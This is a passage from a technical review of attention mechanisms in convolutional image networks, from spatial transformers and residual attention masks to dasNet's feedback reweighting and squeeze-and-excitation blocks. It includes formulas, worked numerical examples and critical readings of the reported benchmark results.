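Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, kept the crop and made it respond smoothly to small changes. Their module, the spatial transformer, has three parts. A localisation network receives the whole image, or a block of feature maps, and outputs the numbers that define a transformation. A grid generator works out which point of the input each output pixel should come from, and a sampler reads the values at those points. For a transformation that can shift, scale, rotate and skew (an affine transformation), the grid generator computes

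$$\begin{pmatrix} x_s \\ y_s \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{11} & \theta_{12} & \theta_{13} \\ \theta_{21} & \theta_{22} & \theta_{23} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $(x_t, y_t)$ is a pixel in the output and $(x_s, y_s)$ is the point in the input that supplies its value. Both sets of coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image.

Suppose $\theta_{11}$ and $\theta_{22}$ are 0.5, $\theta_{13}$ is 0.4, $\theta_{23}$ is −0.2, and $\theta_{12}$ and $\theta_{21}$ are zero. The output corner (−1, −1) takes its value from the input at (−0.1, −0.7), and the corner (1, 1) from (0.9, 0.3). The output is an enlarged view of a region half as wide and half as high as the input. Setting $\theta_{11}$, $\theta_{12}$, $\theta_{21}$ and $\theta_{22}$ to 0.87, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.87 instead would rotate the sampling grid by 30 degrees.

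The source points usually fall between pixels, so the sampler blends the nearest ones. With $U_{nm}$ as the input value in row $n$ and column $m$, and with the source coordinates converted to pixels, bilinear sampling gives

$$V = \sum_{n}\sum_{m} U_{nm}\,\max(0,\,1-|x_s-m|)\,\max(0,\,1-|y_s-n|)$$

At most four pixels have a weight above zero. Suppose that in a single row, column 5 has brightness 10 and column 6 has brightness 30. Sampling at 5.3 gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16, and sampling at 5.31 gives 16.2. The derivative is 20 per pixel, the difference between the two neighbours. If the sampler copied the nearest pixel, it would return 10 at both points and the derivative would be zero, as with a whole-pixel crop in RAM. Because the source coordinates depend smoothly on the six numbers, backpropagation can continue from the sampler into the localisation network.

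The derivative depends only on the pixels next to each sampling point. If the whole crop lies on a uniform background, neighbouring pixels are equal, so the derivative is zero and gives no information about where the object is. Jaderberg and colleagues usually start training with a transformer that leaves its input unchanged, which at least puts the object inside the crop.

Jaderberg and colleagues designed the module to select the relevant region and bring it into a standard pose, so that later layers have less variation to handle. The trained transformers turned distorted digits upright, although the training labels did not specify orientation. When the transformer acts on the input image, the classifier receives no pixels from outside the sampled region. But the localisation network processes the whole image, so the position or angle of the crop could carry some information about the rest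 of it. Jaderberg and colleagues also suggest passing the transformation's parameters to later layers for some tasks, which would give those layers information directly from the localisation network rather than through the crop.

They tested the module on 60 by 60 images, each containing one digit and six fragments of other digits. Adding a spatial transformer cut the error of a fully connected network from 13.2 to 2.0 percent and that of a convolutional network from 3.5 to 1.7 percent. Every network had about 400,000 learned parameters. The plain convolutional network had two convolutional layers. The network that Mnih and colleagues had compared with RAM had only one, and its error was 7.83 percent on a similar task with different clutter. This supports the suspicion that RAM did better partly because it was compared with a weak network.

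On house numbers, Jaderberg and colleagues compared their networks with DRAM, using the result that averages two models and several glimpse paths.

| Network | Error, tight crops | Error, loose crops |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 4.0% | 5.6% |
| DRAM, averaged | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| One spatial transformer at the input | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| Four spatial transformers in successive layers | 3.6% | 3.9% |

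The transformers improved accuracy more on the loose crops. The version with four transformers ran 6 percent slower than the plain convolutional network, so the learned crop did not save computation here.

A single crop is best suited to an image with one object. A fully connected network trained to add two digits, each independently rotated, scaled and positioned at random, had an error of 18.5 percent with one spatial transformer and 5.8 percent with two in parallel. The number of parallel transformers limits how many objects such a network can handle separately.

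To classify photographs of 200 bird species, Jaderberg and colleagues ran two or four transformers in parallel. Each chose the centre of a window half the size of the image, and a separate copy of a pretrained Inception network processed each crop. In the two-transformer model, one transformer learned to find heads and the other bodies, using only the species labels. Accuracy rose from 82.3 percent for a single Inception network to 83.1 percent with two transformers, and to 84.1 percent with four transformers reading from a higher-resolution image. The gain may not come entirely from the learned locations, since the larger models also had more networks and, in the best case, sharper crops. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report a version with fixed windows, which would have separated these effects.

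### Masks that can only strengthen

A network with one spatial transformer depends heavily on a single crop, because later layers can't recover what it leaves out. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to methods that modify the features only once in *Residual Attention Network for Image Classification*. They built their network by stacking many attention modules, so that later modules could refine the output of earlier ones.

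Each module splits into two branches that receive the same feature maps. The trunk branch processes them in the usual way. The mask branch shrinks them several times, which spreads information across the image. It then enlarges them again and outputs a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The mask has a separate value for every position in every filter's output, so it combines spatial attention with filter attention. It was meant to strengthen useful features and suppress noise in different ways at different layers. In an example with a hot-air balloon, an early mask weakens the blue of the sky, and a later one highlights the bottom of the balloon.

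Multiplying the trunk's features by such a mask again and again weakens everything. In a network with twelve modules, a response with a mask value of 0.5 each time would shrink to about one four-thousandth of its size if nothing in between restored it. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied by one plus the mask:

$$H_{i,c} = (1 + M_{i,c})\,F_{i,c}$$

where $F$ is the trunk's output, $i$ is the position and $c$ is the filter. They trained both versions at four depths on CIFAR-10.

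| Layers in the trunk | Error, mask alone | Error, one plus mask |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5.89% | 5.52% |
| 92 | 5.35% | 4.99% |
| 128 | 5.57% | 4.44% |
| 164 | 7.18% | 4.31% |

When the features were multiplied by the mask alone, the deepest of the four networks performed worst, and its responses faded almost to nothing partway through the network. When they were multiplied by one plus the mask, every added module improved performance.

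The change also weakens the selection. The multiplier now lies between 1 and 2, so a module can't remove a feature and can at most double one response relative to another, though over twelve modules these doublings can still build up to a large ratio. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the original features can bypass the mask and reduce its power to select. A dark area in one of these masks therefore means only that the module left the features there unchanged.

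On ImageNet, the 56-layer Residual Attention Network had an error of 21.76 percent, compared with 22.16 percent for ResNet-152, an ordinary network with skip connections. The attention network used about half as many learned parameters and 56 percent as many operations. Its mask branch contains convolutional layers of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying by a mask. An ordinary ResNet-50 has since done better than both, with an error of 20.9 percent in the 2025 AdaptiveNN comparison, using roughly as much computation as ResNet-152.

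Wang and colleagues also constrained the mask to test which kind of attention matters. On CIFAR-10, the error was 5.52 percent with the unconstrained mask, 6.24 percent with a mask meant to act only on filters, and 6.33 percent with a mask meant to act only on positions. The position mask standardized the values within each feature map but still let every filter have its own map, so the results don't show how well a purely spatial mask would do.

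In another test, they trained on deliberately mislabelled images. At the highest noise level, the attention network's error was 15.75 percent, compared with 17.21 percent for an ordinary ResNet. They attribute the difference to the mask blocking misleading corrections on their way back to the trunk. A plain mask could do this, because it multiplies the corrections by a number that can be close to zero. But by this point they had switched to one plus the mask, which multiplies the corrections by at least 1 and so can't block them. The advantage may be real, but this explanation doesn't account for it.

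### Classifying from the weighted features alone

*Learn to Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) prevents the classifier from bypassing the attention weights. An ordinary convolutional classifier ends with a global vector, one list of features that describes the whole image. This network also computes a global vector, but uses it only to score the local features from earlier layers. The classifier receives only the softmax-weighted sum of those local features. If the network uses several layers, it makes one sum for each and can join them into a longer list. The idea was that patches showing the main object, unlike background clutter, should match the description of the whole image.

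With $\ell_i$ as the local features at position $i$ and $g$ as the global vector, they tried two ways of scoring the match:

$$c_i = \langle \ell_i,\, g\rangle \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_i = \langle u,\; \ell_i + g\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and $u$ is a learned list of numbers that is the same for every image.

In the second formula, the global vector has no effect on the weights, because the score equals $\langle u, \ell_i\rangle + \langle u, g\rangle$, the second term is the same at every position, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. Jetley and colleagues noticed the effect in an experiment that combined the global vector from a clear picture of an object with the local features from a more cluttered picture of the same kind of object. The weights shifted towards the object with the first formula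 but stayed the same with the second. They attributed the lack of change to the global features being much smaller than the local ones, but the second formula would give the same result at any size. This selector therefore scores each position by its local features alone, and $u$ comes to represent what objects in the training categories have in common.

The second formula nevertheless gave the best results. Jetley and colleagues tested it on VGG, a widely used convolutional network. With weights at two layers, VGG's error fell from 30.62 to 23.19 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. On bird photographs, it fell from 34.64 to 26.80 percent. But they had also added two convolutional layers to VGG and moved two of its pooling steps (which shrink the feature maps) later in the network. They don't report how this rebuilt network does with equal weights, so the rebuilding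 may account for some of the gain.

When Jetley and colleagues added the same mechanism to a 164-layer ResNet, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. They suggest that skip connections already let selected local features reach the end of the network, which would make the attention weights redundant. But the features learned with attention transferred better to most other datasets than those of the ordinary ResNet. With features learned on CIFAR-10, a simple classifier reached 68.1 percent accuracy on the Caltech-101 photographs, compared with 49.9 percent for the ordinary ResNet.

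In this design, the classifier receives only features scaled by the attention weights, which makes it the strictest of the four. However, thirteen 3 by 3 convolutions in a row can draw on a patch at least 27 pixels wide, and CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide. A high weight at one position of the thirteenth layer can therefore bring in information from most of the image, even though the map shows only a small bright spot. The maps in *Show, Attend and Tell* need the same caution, because the image regions behind neighbouring positions overlap heavily.

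### Spatial modules in 2025 and 2026

The accuracy records from these four papers have since been beaten. Guo and colleagues place the spatial transformer at the start of a second phase of visual attention and describe the most recent phase as self-attention, in which each position computes weights over all the others. Parts of the earlier designs are still used, often in systems with a different purpose.

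The sampler from the spatial transformer has become a standard tool for aligning images. *Fast and Accurate Monomodal 3D High Resolution Deep Registration* (2026) describes a network that aligns scans of fruit fly larva brains with a template. The network predicts a separate shift for every point in the volume, instead of six numbers for the whole image, and the sampler uses the shifts to warp the scan. In *Distributed Image Semantic Communication via Nonlinear Transform Coding* (2025), spatial transformers align the compressed features of two related images so that each can help reconstruct the other. Both methods match one image to another rather than leave out part of an image, so neither uses attention in the original sense.

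Some recognition systems still use learned transformations. *CBAM-STN-TPS-YOLO* (2025) adds them to a plant detector, together with CBAM, a module that combines a spatial map with filter weights. It replaces the affine transformation with a flexible one, because shifting, scaling and rotating can't straighten a bent leaf. Jaderberg and colleagues had already tried the same kind of flexible warp on digits. A separate localisation network duplicates much of the classifier's work, because it has to extract enough information from the image to correct its pose. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) therefore lets the two share parameters. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) names deformable convolution as the most prominent method of this family in current architectures. Deformable convolution shifts the individual points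 at which a filter reads its input, rather than cropping the whole image.

The softmax-weighted sum is more common, especially as the last step on top of a large pretrained network. Researchers freeze the network and train only a small "attentive probe", which scores the features at each position against a learned vector and passes the weighted sum to a classifier. *Video Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures for Facial Expression Recognition* (2026) uses such a probe in place of a plain average and cites a 17 percent gain from doing so on a standard video dataset. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to diagnose what a frozen network's features contain. It also averages only the features from a region that people have marked as relevant, which gives an upper bound because a real selector could not rely on such markings. Related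 pooling layers appear in image-and-text models such as CLIP and CoCa, according to *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025). Many of these pretrained networks are transformers, which use self-attention instead of convolution, but the weighted sum works the same way.

Medical slides are another major use of soft attention. A tissue slide can be so large that software cuts it into many patches, but the training data give only one label per slide. *ReaMIL* (2026) describes attention-weighted pooling as the standard way to combine the patches. *Do Foundation Models See Biology?* (2026) applies this pooling to brain tumour slides, with each patch playing the same role as a grid position in a caption model. The weights are appealing because a pathologist can look at the most heavily weighted patches.

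However, these weights can be unstable. Ye, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *ASMIL*, tracked them while training four methods on two public collections of slides and found that they kept shifting from one pass over the data to the next. Two copies of the same model saved at different points in training may therefore direct a pathologist to different patches of the same slide. The weights also tend to concentrate on too few patches, which softmax encourages by exponentiating the scores. A patch with a score of 5 gets 148 times the weight of a patch with a score of 0, whereas a sigmoid, which levels off at 1, would give it only about twice as much. To address both problems, *ASMIL* adds a second model, with a normalized sigmoid, to steady the weights. This improved existing methods' F1 scores, a combined measure of missed and false detections, by up to 10.73 percent.

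## Reweighting filters by feedback over several passes

The 2014 system dasNet processes each image several times and weights filters, whereas the soft attention maps of the last section mostly weight positions. The filters themselves stay fixed, and a selector bases each new set of weights on the results of the previous pass. Stollenga and colleagues compare the repeated passes to the way a bird expert needs more than a glance to tell two very similar species apart.

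### From a first guess to a new set of weights

The underlying network is a Maxout network, one of the most accurate image classifiers of its time. It has three convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, and a softmax that outputs the class probabilities. After each convolution, the network divides the feature maps into small groups and keeps only the largest response in each group at each position.

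dasNet applies its weights just before this step, so they can change which response survives. Suppose two maps in a group have responses of 5 and 4 at some position. With equal weights, the 5 gets through. With weights of 0.64 and 1.73, the responses become 3.2 and 6.9, and the second map's response gets through instead.

On the first pass, every weight is 1, so the network behaves as it would without reweighting. The selector then collects an observation made up of the average of every feature map, the activations of the fully connected layer, and the class probabilities. The averages don't record where a filter responded. On a 4 by 4 grid, a map with a single response of 16 and zeros elsewhere has the same average as a map with a response of 1 everywhere. Stollenga and colleagues still expected the averages to be informative enough.

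The selector, which they call a policy, multiplies the observation $o$ by a matrix of learned numbers $\theta$. This gives one score $s_j$ per filter, and a scaled softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$s = \theta\,o, \qquad a_j = n\,\frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of weights, and multiplying by it makes the average weight 1. Without this factor, a thousand filters would have an average weight of one thousandth, and their responses would almost vanish.

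With three filters and scores of 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 4.72. The weights are about 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64. Strengthening the first filter therefore weakens the other two by about a third, even though their scores haven't changed.

This competition is much weaker in dasNet itself, which has close to a thousand weights. If one of a thousand filters has a score of 1 and the rest have 0, its weight is 2.71 and the others drop only to 0.998. To weaken a filter noticeably, the selector has to lower that filter's own score or raise the scores of many others. All the layers share one softmax, so strengthening many filters in one layer lowers the weights in the other layers. dasNet computes every feature map on every pass, so its attention is soft and it needs more computation than the original network.

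After the second pass, the selector makes a new observation and computes new weights, and the cycle continues. The label comes from the last pass. The main experiments always used five steps. Stollenga and colleagues considered letting the network run until it met a stopping condition, but decided this would be a serious limitation in real-time applications, which need a predictable processing time.

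### Evolving a million numbers

The matrix $\theta$ has a row for every weight and a column for every number in the observation. There are nearly a thousand of each, so the matrix holds about a million numbers. The training data include the correct label for each image but no correct filter weights. Stollenga and colleagues therefore treated the choice of weights as a reinforcement learning problem in which the score comes after the last pass, but they judged standard reinforcement learning methods impractical for so many parameters.

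They instead used an evolutionary method, Separable Natural Evolution Strategies (SNES). For each number in the matrix, SNES keeps a bell curve with its own mean and spread. In each generation, it draws 50 matrices from these curves, runs the network with each matrix on a batch of training images, and scores the results. It then moves the means towards the matrices that scored well and adjusts the spreads. SNES needs only the scores, so it doesn't have to differentiate the network.

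A more powerful version of the method would also track how the numbers vary together. For a million numbers, this would require a table with a trillion entries, whereas SNES keeps only a million spreads. Training the selector took about four days on one graphics card, in addition to the time to train the original network.

Backpropagation was also possible in principle. Small changes to dasNet's weights usually change its output smoothly, unlike small shifts of RAM's crop, and several later systems train feedback this way. But the loss that Stollenga and colleagues chose has a jump in it that a derivative can't register. For each image, the loss is

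$$L = -\lambda \log v_d$$

where $v_d$ is the probability of the correct class after the last pass. The factor $\lambda$ is 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0.005 if it is right.

A misclassified image whose correct class has a probability of 0.3 adds 1.20 to the loss. A correctly classified image with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.0026, so about 470 such images add as much as the misclassified one. Stollenga and colleagues chose the two factors to focus training on the difficult images.

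The same loss also penalizes the selector for making the network misclassify images it had labeled correctly. If the new weights lower the output for the correct class from 0.50 to 0.45 and another class overtakes it, the loss for that image rises from 0.0035 to 0.80. Making the network more confident about an image it already labels correctly reduces the loss by almost nothing.

### How much the extra passes helped

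Stollenga and colleagues tested dasNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table includes their comparison with Network in Network, a competing design from 2013.

| Network | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout, as first published | 9.38% | 38.57% |
| Maxout, retrained for dasNet | 9.61% | 34.54% |
| dasNet | 9.22% | 33.78% |
| Network in Network | 10.41% | 35.68% |
| Network in Network, augmented data | 8.81% | not given |

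Both the preprint and the published paper claim a 6 percent relative improvement over the original network. The error rates in the table show a relative improvement of about 4 percent on CIFAR-10 and 2 percent on CIFAR-100. Each test set has 10,000 images, so dasNet made 39 fewer mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 76 fewer on CIFAR-100.

These differences are small. On CIFAR-10, the retrained Maxout network was 0.23 points worse than the published one, which is more than half of dasNet's gain over the retrained network. Stollenga and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it's hard to say how much of the gain would remain after retraining.

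The preprint also claims a new record. The published version limits this claim to networks trained without augmented data, since Network in Network did better with augmentation. Yet Stollenga and colleagues write that they trained their Maxout network with data augmentation. They may mean only the contrast normalisation and similar preprocessing mentioned in the same sentence. If they did use augmentation, the fairer comparison is with Network in Network's 8.81 percent with augmentation.

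The dasNet experiments didn't include a single fixed set of filter weights, evolved in the same way but used for every image. Such weights might have corrected some general imbalance in the trained network, so part of dasNet's gain could come from that correction rather than from adjusting the filters to each image.

Stollenga and colleagues also trained two small two-layer dasNets on CIFAR-100, one for one step of feedback and the other for two, then ran both for up to nine steps. Accuracy stayed between about 44 and 45 percent, peaking at the number of steps used in training and declining slightly afterwards. They emphasise that the feedback remained stable, but the selector seems to have learned adjustments for a particular number of steps rather than a general way of refining a guess.

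### A cat first called a dog

In one published example, the network at first labels a photograph of a cat as "dog", an understandable mistake because the cat looks a little like a puppy. On the second pass, the probability of "cat" rises sharply and overtakes that of "dog". It falls slightly on later passes, but the final answer is still "cat".

Stollenga and colleagues compared the feature maps from the last pass with those from the first. In the lowest layer, some maps emphasised the surroundings more and others emphasised the eyes less. Almost every map in the second layer became stronger. The changes were most complicated in the third layer, where some pixels became stronger and others weaker within the same map. The researchers acknowledge that these effects are hard to analyse and call visualising high-level filters an open problem.

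A filter's weight multiplies its whole map by one number, so it can't produce such a pattern by itself. The pattern must come from the reweighted lower layers, which change the third layer's input, or from the maxout step, where the largest value can come from different maps at different positions. The pictures show the combined effect of hundreds of weights, so they don't reveal which ones changed the classification from dog to cat.

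To check whether the selector used its weights well, Stollenga and colleagues tried to classify images from the weights alone. They took a dasNet trained for two steps and recorded its final filter weights for each image. A method that compares each image with its 15 nearest neighbours got 40.70 percent of the labels right, and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, got 45.74 percent. The researchers call this similar to dasNet's own performance. They don't name the dataset, but the scores match those of the small networks on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would get 1 percent right.

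The weights clearly vary from image to image and carry information about the label, but the evidence that the selector uses them well is much weaker. The selector's input already includes the class probabilities and the activations from which the network computes them. Even a random matrix would probably pass much of this information on to the weights, and a classifier could recover it from them. Stollenga and colleagues concluded in the preprint that the weights are "purposefully used", but dropped this phrase from the published version. A later section discusses whether such weights can explain an individual decision.

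### Opening the gates for a chosen class

dasNet's selector has only the network's own first attempt to work with. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, instead gave the network a class to look for and adjusted its responses to favour that class. They placed a gate on every unit of the convolutional layers, so each position in each feature map has its own multiplier between 0 and 1. This is finer than filter attention, and the gates can only weaken a response or leave it unchanged.

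The method has no trained selector. For a chosen class $k$ with score $s_k$, it searches for the gate values $z$ that make the score as high as possible while keeping few gates open. Each round updates every gate by

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\left(\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial z} - \lambda\right)$$

and cuts off any value below 0 or above 1. The step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $\lambda$ is a penalty for keeping a gate open.

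Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and all gates start at 1. If opening a gate lowers the "panda" score at a rate of 2, the gate moves to 1 + 0.1 × (−2 − 0.5) = 0.75. A gate that raises the score at a rate of only 0.2 moves to 0.97, because 0.2 is less than the penalty. A gate that raises the score at a rate of 3 stays fully open. The search takes 10 to 50 rounds, each with a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the derivatives.

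In one example, two standard networks labelled a crowded picture of animals "comic book". When Cao and colleagues specified "panda", "tiger" or "gorilla", the gates suppressed most of the other animals, and a map of the remaining influential pixels showed where the chosen animal was.

They tested how well the networks located objects in about 50,000 ImageNet photographs, giving each network the correct label and having it output a box around the object. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by more than half. GoogLeNet, an early Inception network, had an error of 38.8 percent with feedback, compared with 44.6 percent for a map computed from the same network's gradients without feedback. VGG had an error of 40.2 percent with feedback alone, compared with 34.3 percent for a VGG network trained on the true boxes.

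Cao and colleagues also used the gates to improve classification indirectly. GoogLeNet first predicted five labels for the whole image, and the feedback process found a box for each. The network then classified an enlarged crop of each box, and the most confident of the resulting 25 labels became the final answers. The error fell from 32.28 to 30.49 percent, and by almost five points for images in which the object covered less than a fifth of the area.

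The gain therefore came from new crops, cut from the photograph at full resolution, rather than from the gated responses. Small objects benefited most, as one would expect when a crop adds detail. Cao and colleagues don't compare these crops with five fixed or random ones, so some of the improvement may come from classifying more views of the image. *A Neural Network Model of Spatial and Feature-Based Attention* (2025) uses gates of this kind to add top-down attention to its network.

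### Which filters to strengthen, and in which layer

Neuroscientists have proposed that attention amplifies neurons according to how strongly they prefer the thing a person is looking for. A similar rule for a network looking for toasters would strengthen the filters that respond most to toasters. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, tested this rule in VGG-16, a version of VGG with 13 convolutional layers.

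They first measured each filter's tuning to a category. The tuning value $f$ is the filter's average response to images of the category, minus its average response to all images, divided by the standard deviation. They then multiplied the filter's whole map by

$$1 + \beta f$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of attention. If a filter's average response is 3, its standard deviation is 2, and its average response to toasters is 4, its tuning value is 0.5. With a strength of 0.75, the multiplier is 1.375. A filter with a tuning value of −0.5 has a multiplier of 0.625. The multipliers depend only on the category and stay the same for every image, so this isn't filter attention in the strict sense used here, where the weights depend on the input.

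As an alternative, Lindsay and Miller replaced the tuning value with a gradient value, which measures how a change in the filter's response would affect the classifier's error. The gradient depends on how the rest of the network uses the response, whereas tuning describes only what the filter responds to. The two values were loosely correlated, with the correlation rising from about 0.2 in the early layers to 0.5 in the late ones. Even in the last four layers, some filters strongly tuned to a category had negative gradient values, so strengthening them made the network less likely to recognise that category. For example, a filter might respond strongly to the metal surface of a toaster, but its response might raise the network's score for a kettle.

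The test images contained either two overlaid photographs or four photographs in a grid. For each of 20 categories, a classifier decided whether an object of that category was present. Without attention, accuracy was 64.4 percent on the overlaid images and 55.6 percent on the grids, where guessing would give 50 percent. Tuning-based attention in the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 and 22.8 points, respectively. These are best-case figures, because Lindsay and Miller selected the attention strength that worked best for each category and layer.

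Attention helped less in earlier layers, and the choice of rule mattered more there. Gradient values worked significantly better than tuning values in layers 5 to 8 on the overlaid images and 5 to 9 on the grids, but the two did equally well at the end of the network. To find out why, Lindsay and Miller applied attention in one layer and recorded how later layers responded to striped patterns. Strengthening the filters tuned to a pattern in one layer didn't reliably strengthen the filters tuned to it in the next, so the effect faded in later layers. With gradient values, the changes at first had little to do with tuning, but by the final layer they favoured the filters that preferred the pattern.

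The same mismatch explains why applying tuning-based attention to all the layers at once was no better than applying it to a single layer. Attention in one layer could work against attention in a later one. This matters for dasNet, which adjusts the filters in every convolutional layer together. Its selector was evolved on the final result, so it could in principle find combinations that don't cancel out. However, Stollenga and colleagues didn't test the layers separately.

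Lindsay and Miller also compared weights on filters with weights on positions in the same network. The task was to detect a particular orientation in one quarter of an image that contained two striped patches. Position weights did more to separate responses to images with the target from responses to images without it. Filter weights did more to lower the evidence needed for a "yes", because they made everything in the image look more like the target.

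### The cost of looking for something

Lowering the evidence needed for a "yes" produces false alarms. Luo, Roads and Love (2021), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this effect using learned filter weights instead of weights derived from tuning. They inserted one weight for each of the 512 filters after the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 and trained these weights by backpropagation, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They trained a separate set of weights for each target category.

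During training, a number $\alpha$ set the weight of the target category's images in the loss, and the other 999 categories split the remaining weight equally. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the target counted as much as any other category. At 0.5, it counted as much as all the others combined, and at 1, the others didn't count.

Luo and colleagues trained weights for 200 categories at five levels of attention. As attention increased, the network recognised more of the targets but also reported more targets that weren't there, and training reduced more of the filter weights to zero. The network was best at telling targets from other images at an attention level of 0.5. The pattern was the same for ordinary photographs, overlaid pairs, and unaltered photographs that other researchers had collected because networks tend to misclassify them.

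At that level, the 512 weights also did better than retraining the network's final layer, which has about four million. Luo and colleagues suggest that by the final layer it may be too late to change how the network represents the image.

Luo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a well-known picture of a dalmatian that is hard to make out against a spotted background. VGG's best guess was "shower curtain", at 5 percent. With the weights for "dalmatian", it gave that label 55 percent. The difficulty with such weights is that someone first had to suggest that the picture contained a dalmatian. Luo and colleagues distinguish their method from dasNet because, in their view, a goal has to come from outside the visual system, whereas dasNet derives its weights by processing the image repeatedly.

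### Training the feedback by backpropagation

Later systems did not use evolution. *Feedback Networks* (2016) processes an image repeatedly with a recurrent convolutional network and computes a loss after every pass, so the network has to attempt the whole task each time and cannot use the early passes only to extract simple features. dasNet scored only the last pass, but it began with a network that could already classify images.

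In *Cognitive Steering in Deep Neural Networks via Long-Range Modulatory Feedback Connections*, Konkle and Alvarez (2023) trained a system much closer to dasNet. They added feedback connections to AlexNet, an eight-layer convolutional network from 2012. After a first pass, later layers send signals back to earlier ones. On the next pass, each affected layer multiplies its responses by $1 + F$, where $F$ is the feedback signal, so a positive signal strengthens a response and a negative one weakens it.

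The network learns how strongly each channel in the later layer should influence each channel in the earlier one. Feedback from the output layer, which has no spatial positions, multiplies every position in a feature map by the same number, as in dasNet. Feedback from another convolutional layer can vary across the image, so it combines filter attention with spatial attention.

Konkle and Alvarez trained the entire network on ImageNet, including the feedback connections, with a loss that averaged the errors of the first and second passes. All three versions they tried were more accurate than an AlexNet trained in the same way without feedback. The second pass was more accurate than the first, and accuracy levelled off after the third, even though training had used only two passes. dasNet, by contrast, became less accurate when it ran for longer than in training.

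The extra learned parameters may account for part of the improvement, as Konkle and Alvarez acknowledge. But even the first pass, which doesn't use the feedback connections, was slightly more accurate than the ordinary AlexNet. Training with feedback therefore seems to have improved the filters themselves. DasNet couldn't do this because it left the original network unchanged.

One of their examples resembles the cat that dasNet first called a dog. The network labels a photograph of an insect among leaves "fig" on the first pass and "ringlet", a kind of butterfly, on the second. An importance map, computed by switching off parts of the network, indicates that the first answer depended mostly on the leaves. On the second pass, the score for "fig" no longer depended on the region showing the insect.

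The feedback can also carry a goal from outside the network. Konkle and Alvarez replaced the signal from the output layer with one representing a category they wanted the network to find. They tested this on pairs of photographs placed side by side or laid over each other. The ordinary AlexNet was 77.0 percent accurate on single photographs, but only 23.6 percent on the side-by-side pairs and 1.0 percent on the overlaid ones. Steering the feedback towards one of the two categories greatly improved recognition. When they steered it towards absent categories, multiplicative feedback prevented widespread false alarms.

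Other systems add the feedback signal to the response instead. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computes a context value between −1 and 1 for each response and adds it on the next pass. Multiplying a response of 0 by 1.73 still gives 0, but adding 0.5 gives 0.5. Addition can therefore fill in a pattern that the filter missed, but it can also produce evidence for an object that isn't there. Konkle and Alvarez attribute the strong false alarms of some earlier models to additive signals. In *The Impact of Recurrent Circuitry on Emergent Orthogonal Category Structure*, Luo, Alvarez and Konkle compare AlexNets with the two kinds of feedback to see how each changes the way a network arranges its categories.

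Much of the recent work uses feedback to model the brain. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* trains one model on tasks such as visual search and separating a figure from its background, and reports that attention improved both learning speed and accuracy in object recognition. *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences* extends the idea to networks that process sight and sound together, and finds that networks that differ only in their feedback connections behave differently. For ordinary image classification, repeated passes add considerable computation. Squeeze-and-excitation networks avoid this by computing filter weights within a single pass.

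## Reweighting filters in a single pass

dasNet has to run the whole network once before it can compute any filter weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks*, removed the extra passes by computing a layer's weights from that layer's own feature maps. Their squeeze-and-excitation (SE) block sits between one layer and the next. It produces one weight per feature map, multiplies the maps by these weights, and passes them on.

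### From averages to weights

The "squeeze" step averages each feature map over all its positions. The "excitation" step sends the averages through two small layers and a sigmoid, a function that turns any score $x$ into a number between 0 and 1 by computing $1/(1+e^{-x})$. With $u_{c,i,j}$ as the response of filter $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of an $H$ by $W$ map, the block computes

$$z_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} u_{c,i,j}, \qquad s = \sigma\big(W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 z)\big), \qquad y_{c,i,j} = s_c\,u_{c,i,j}$$

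where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of learned numbers. The first small layer is narrow. With 256 filters and the usual reduction ratio of 16, it shrinks 256 averages to 16 hidden values, and the second layer expands these back to 256 scores.

In the first section's example, filters A and B had averages of 1 and 2. Suppose a single hidden unit adds them, giving 3, and the output weights are −1 and +1. The scores are then −3 and 3, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.05 and 0.95. The block nearly switches off filter A and leaves filter B almost unchanged, so the classifier's output is still "dog". If training had produced output weights of +1 and −1 instead, the new averages would be 0.95 and 0.09, and the output would be "cat".

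If a block's only hidden unit adds the averages of two filters, then averages of 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0 all give 3, and therefore the same weights. Real blocks have more hidden units, but still far fewer than filters, so they lose some differences between images.

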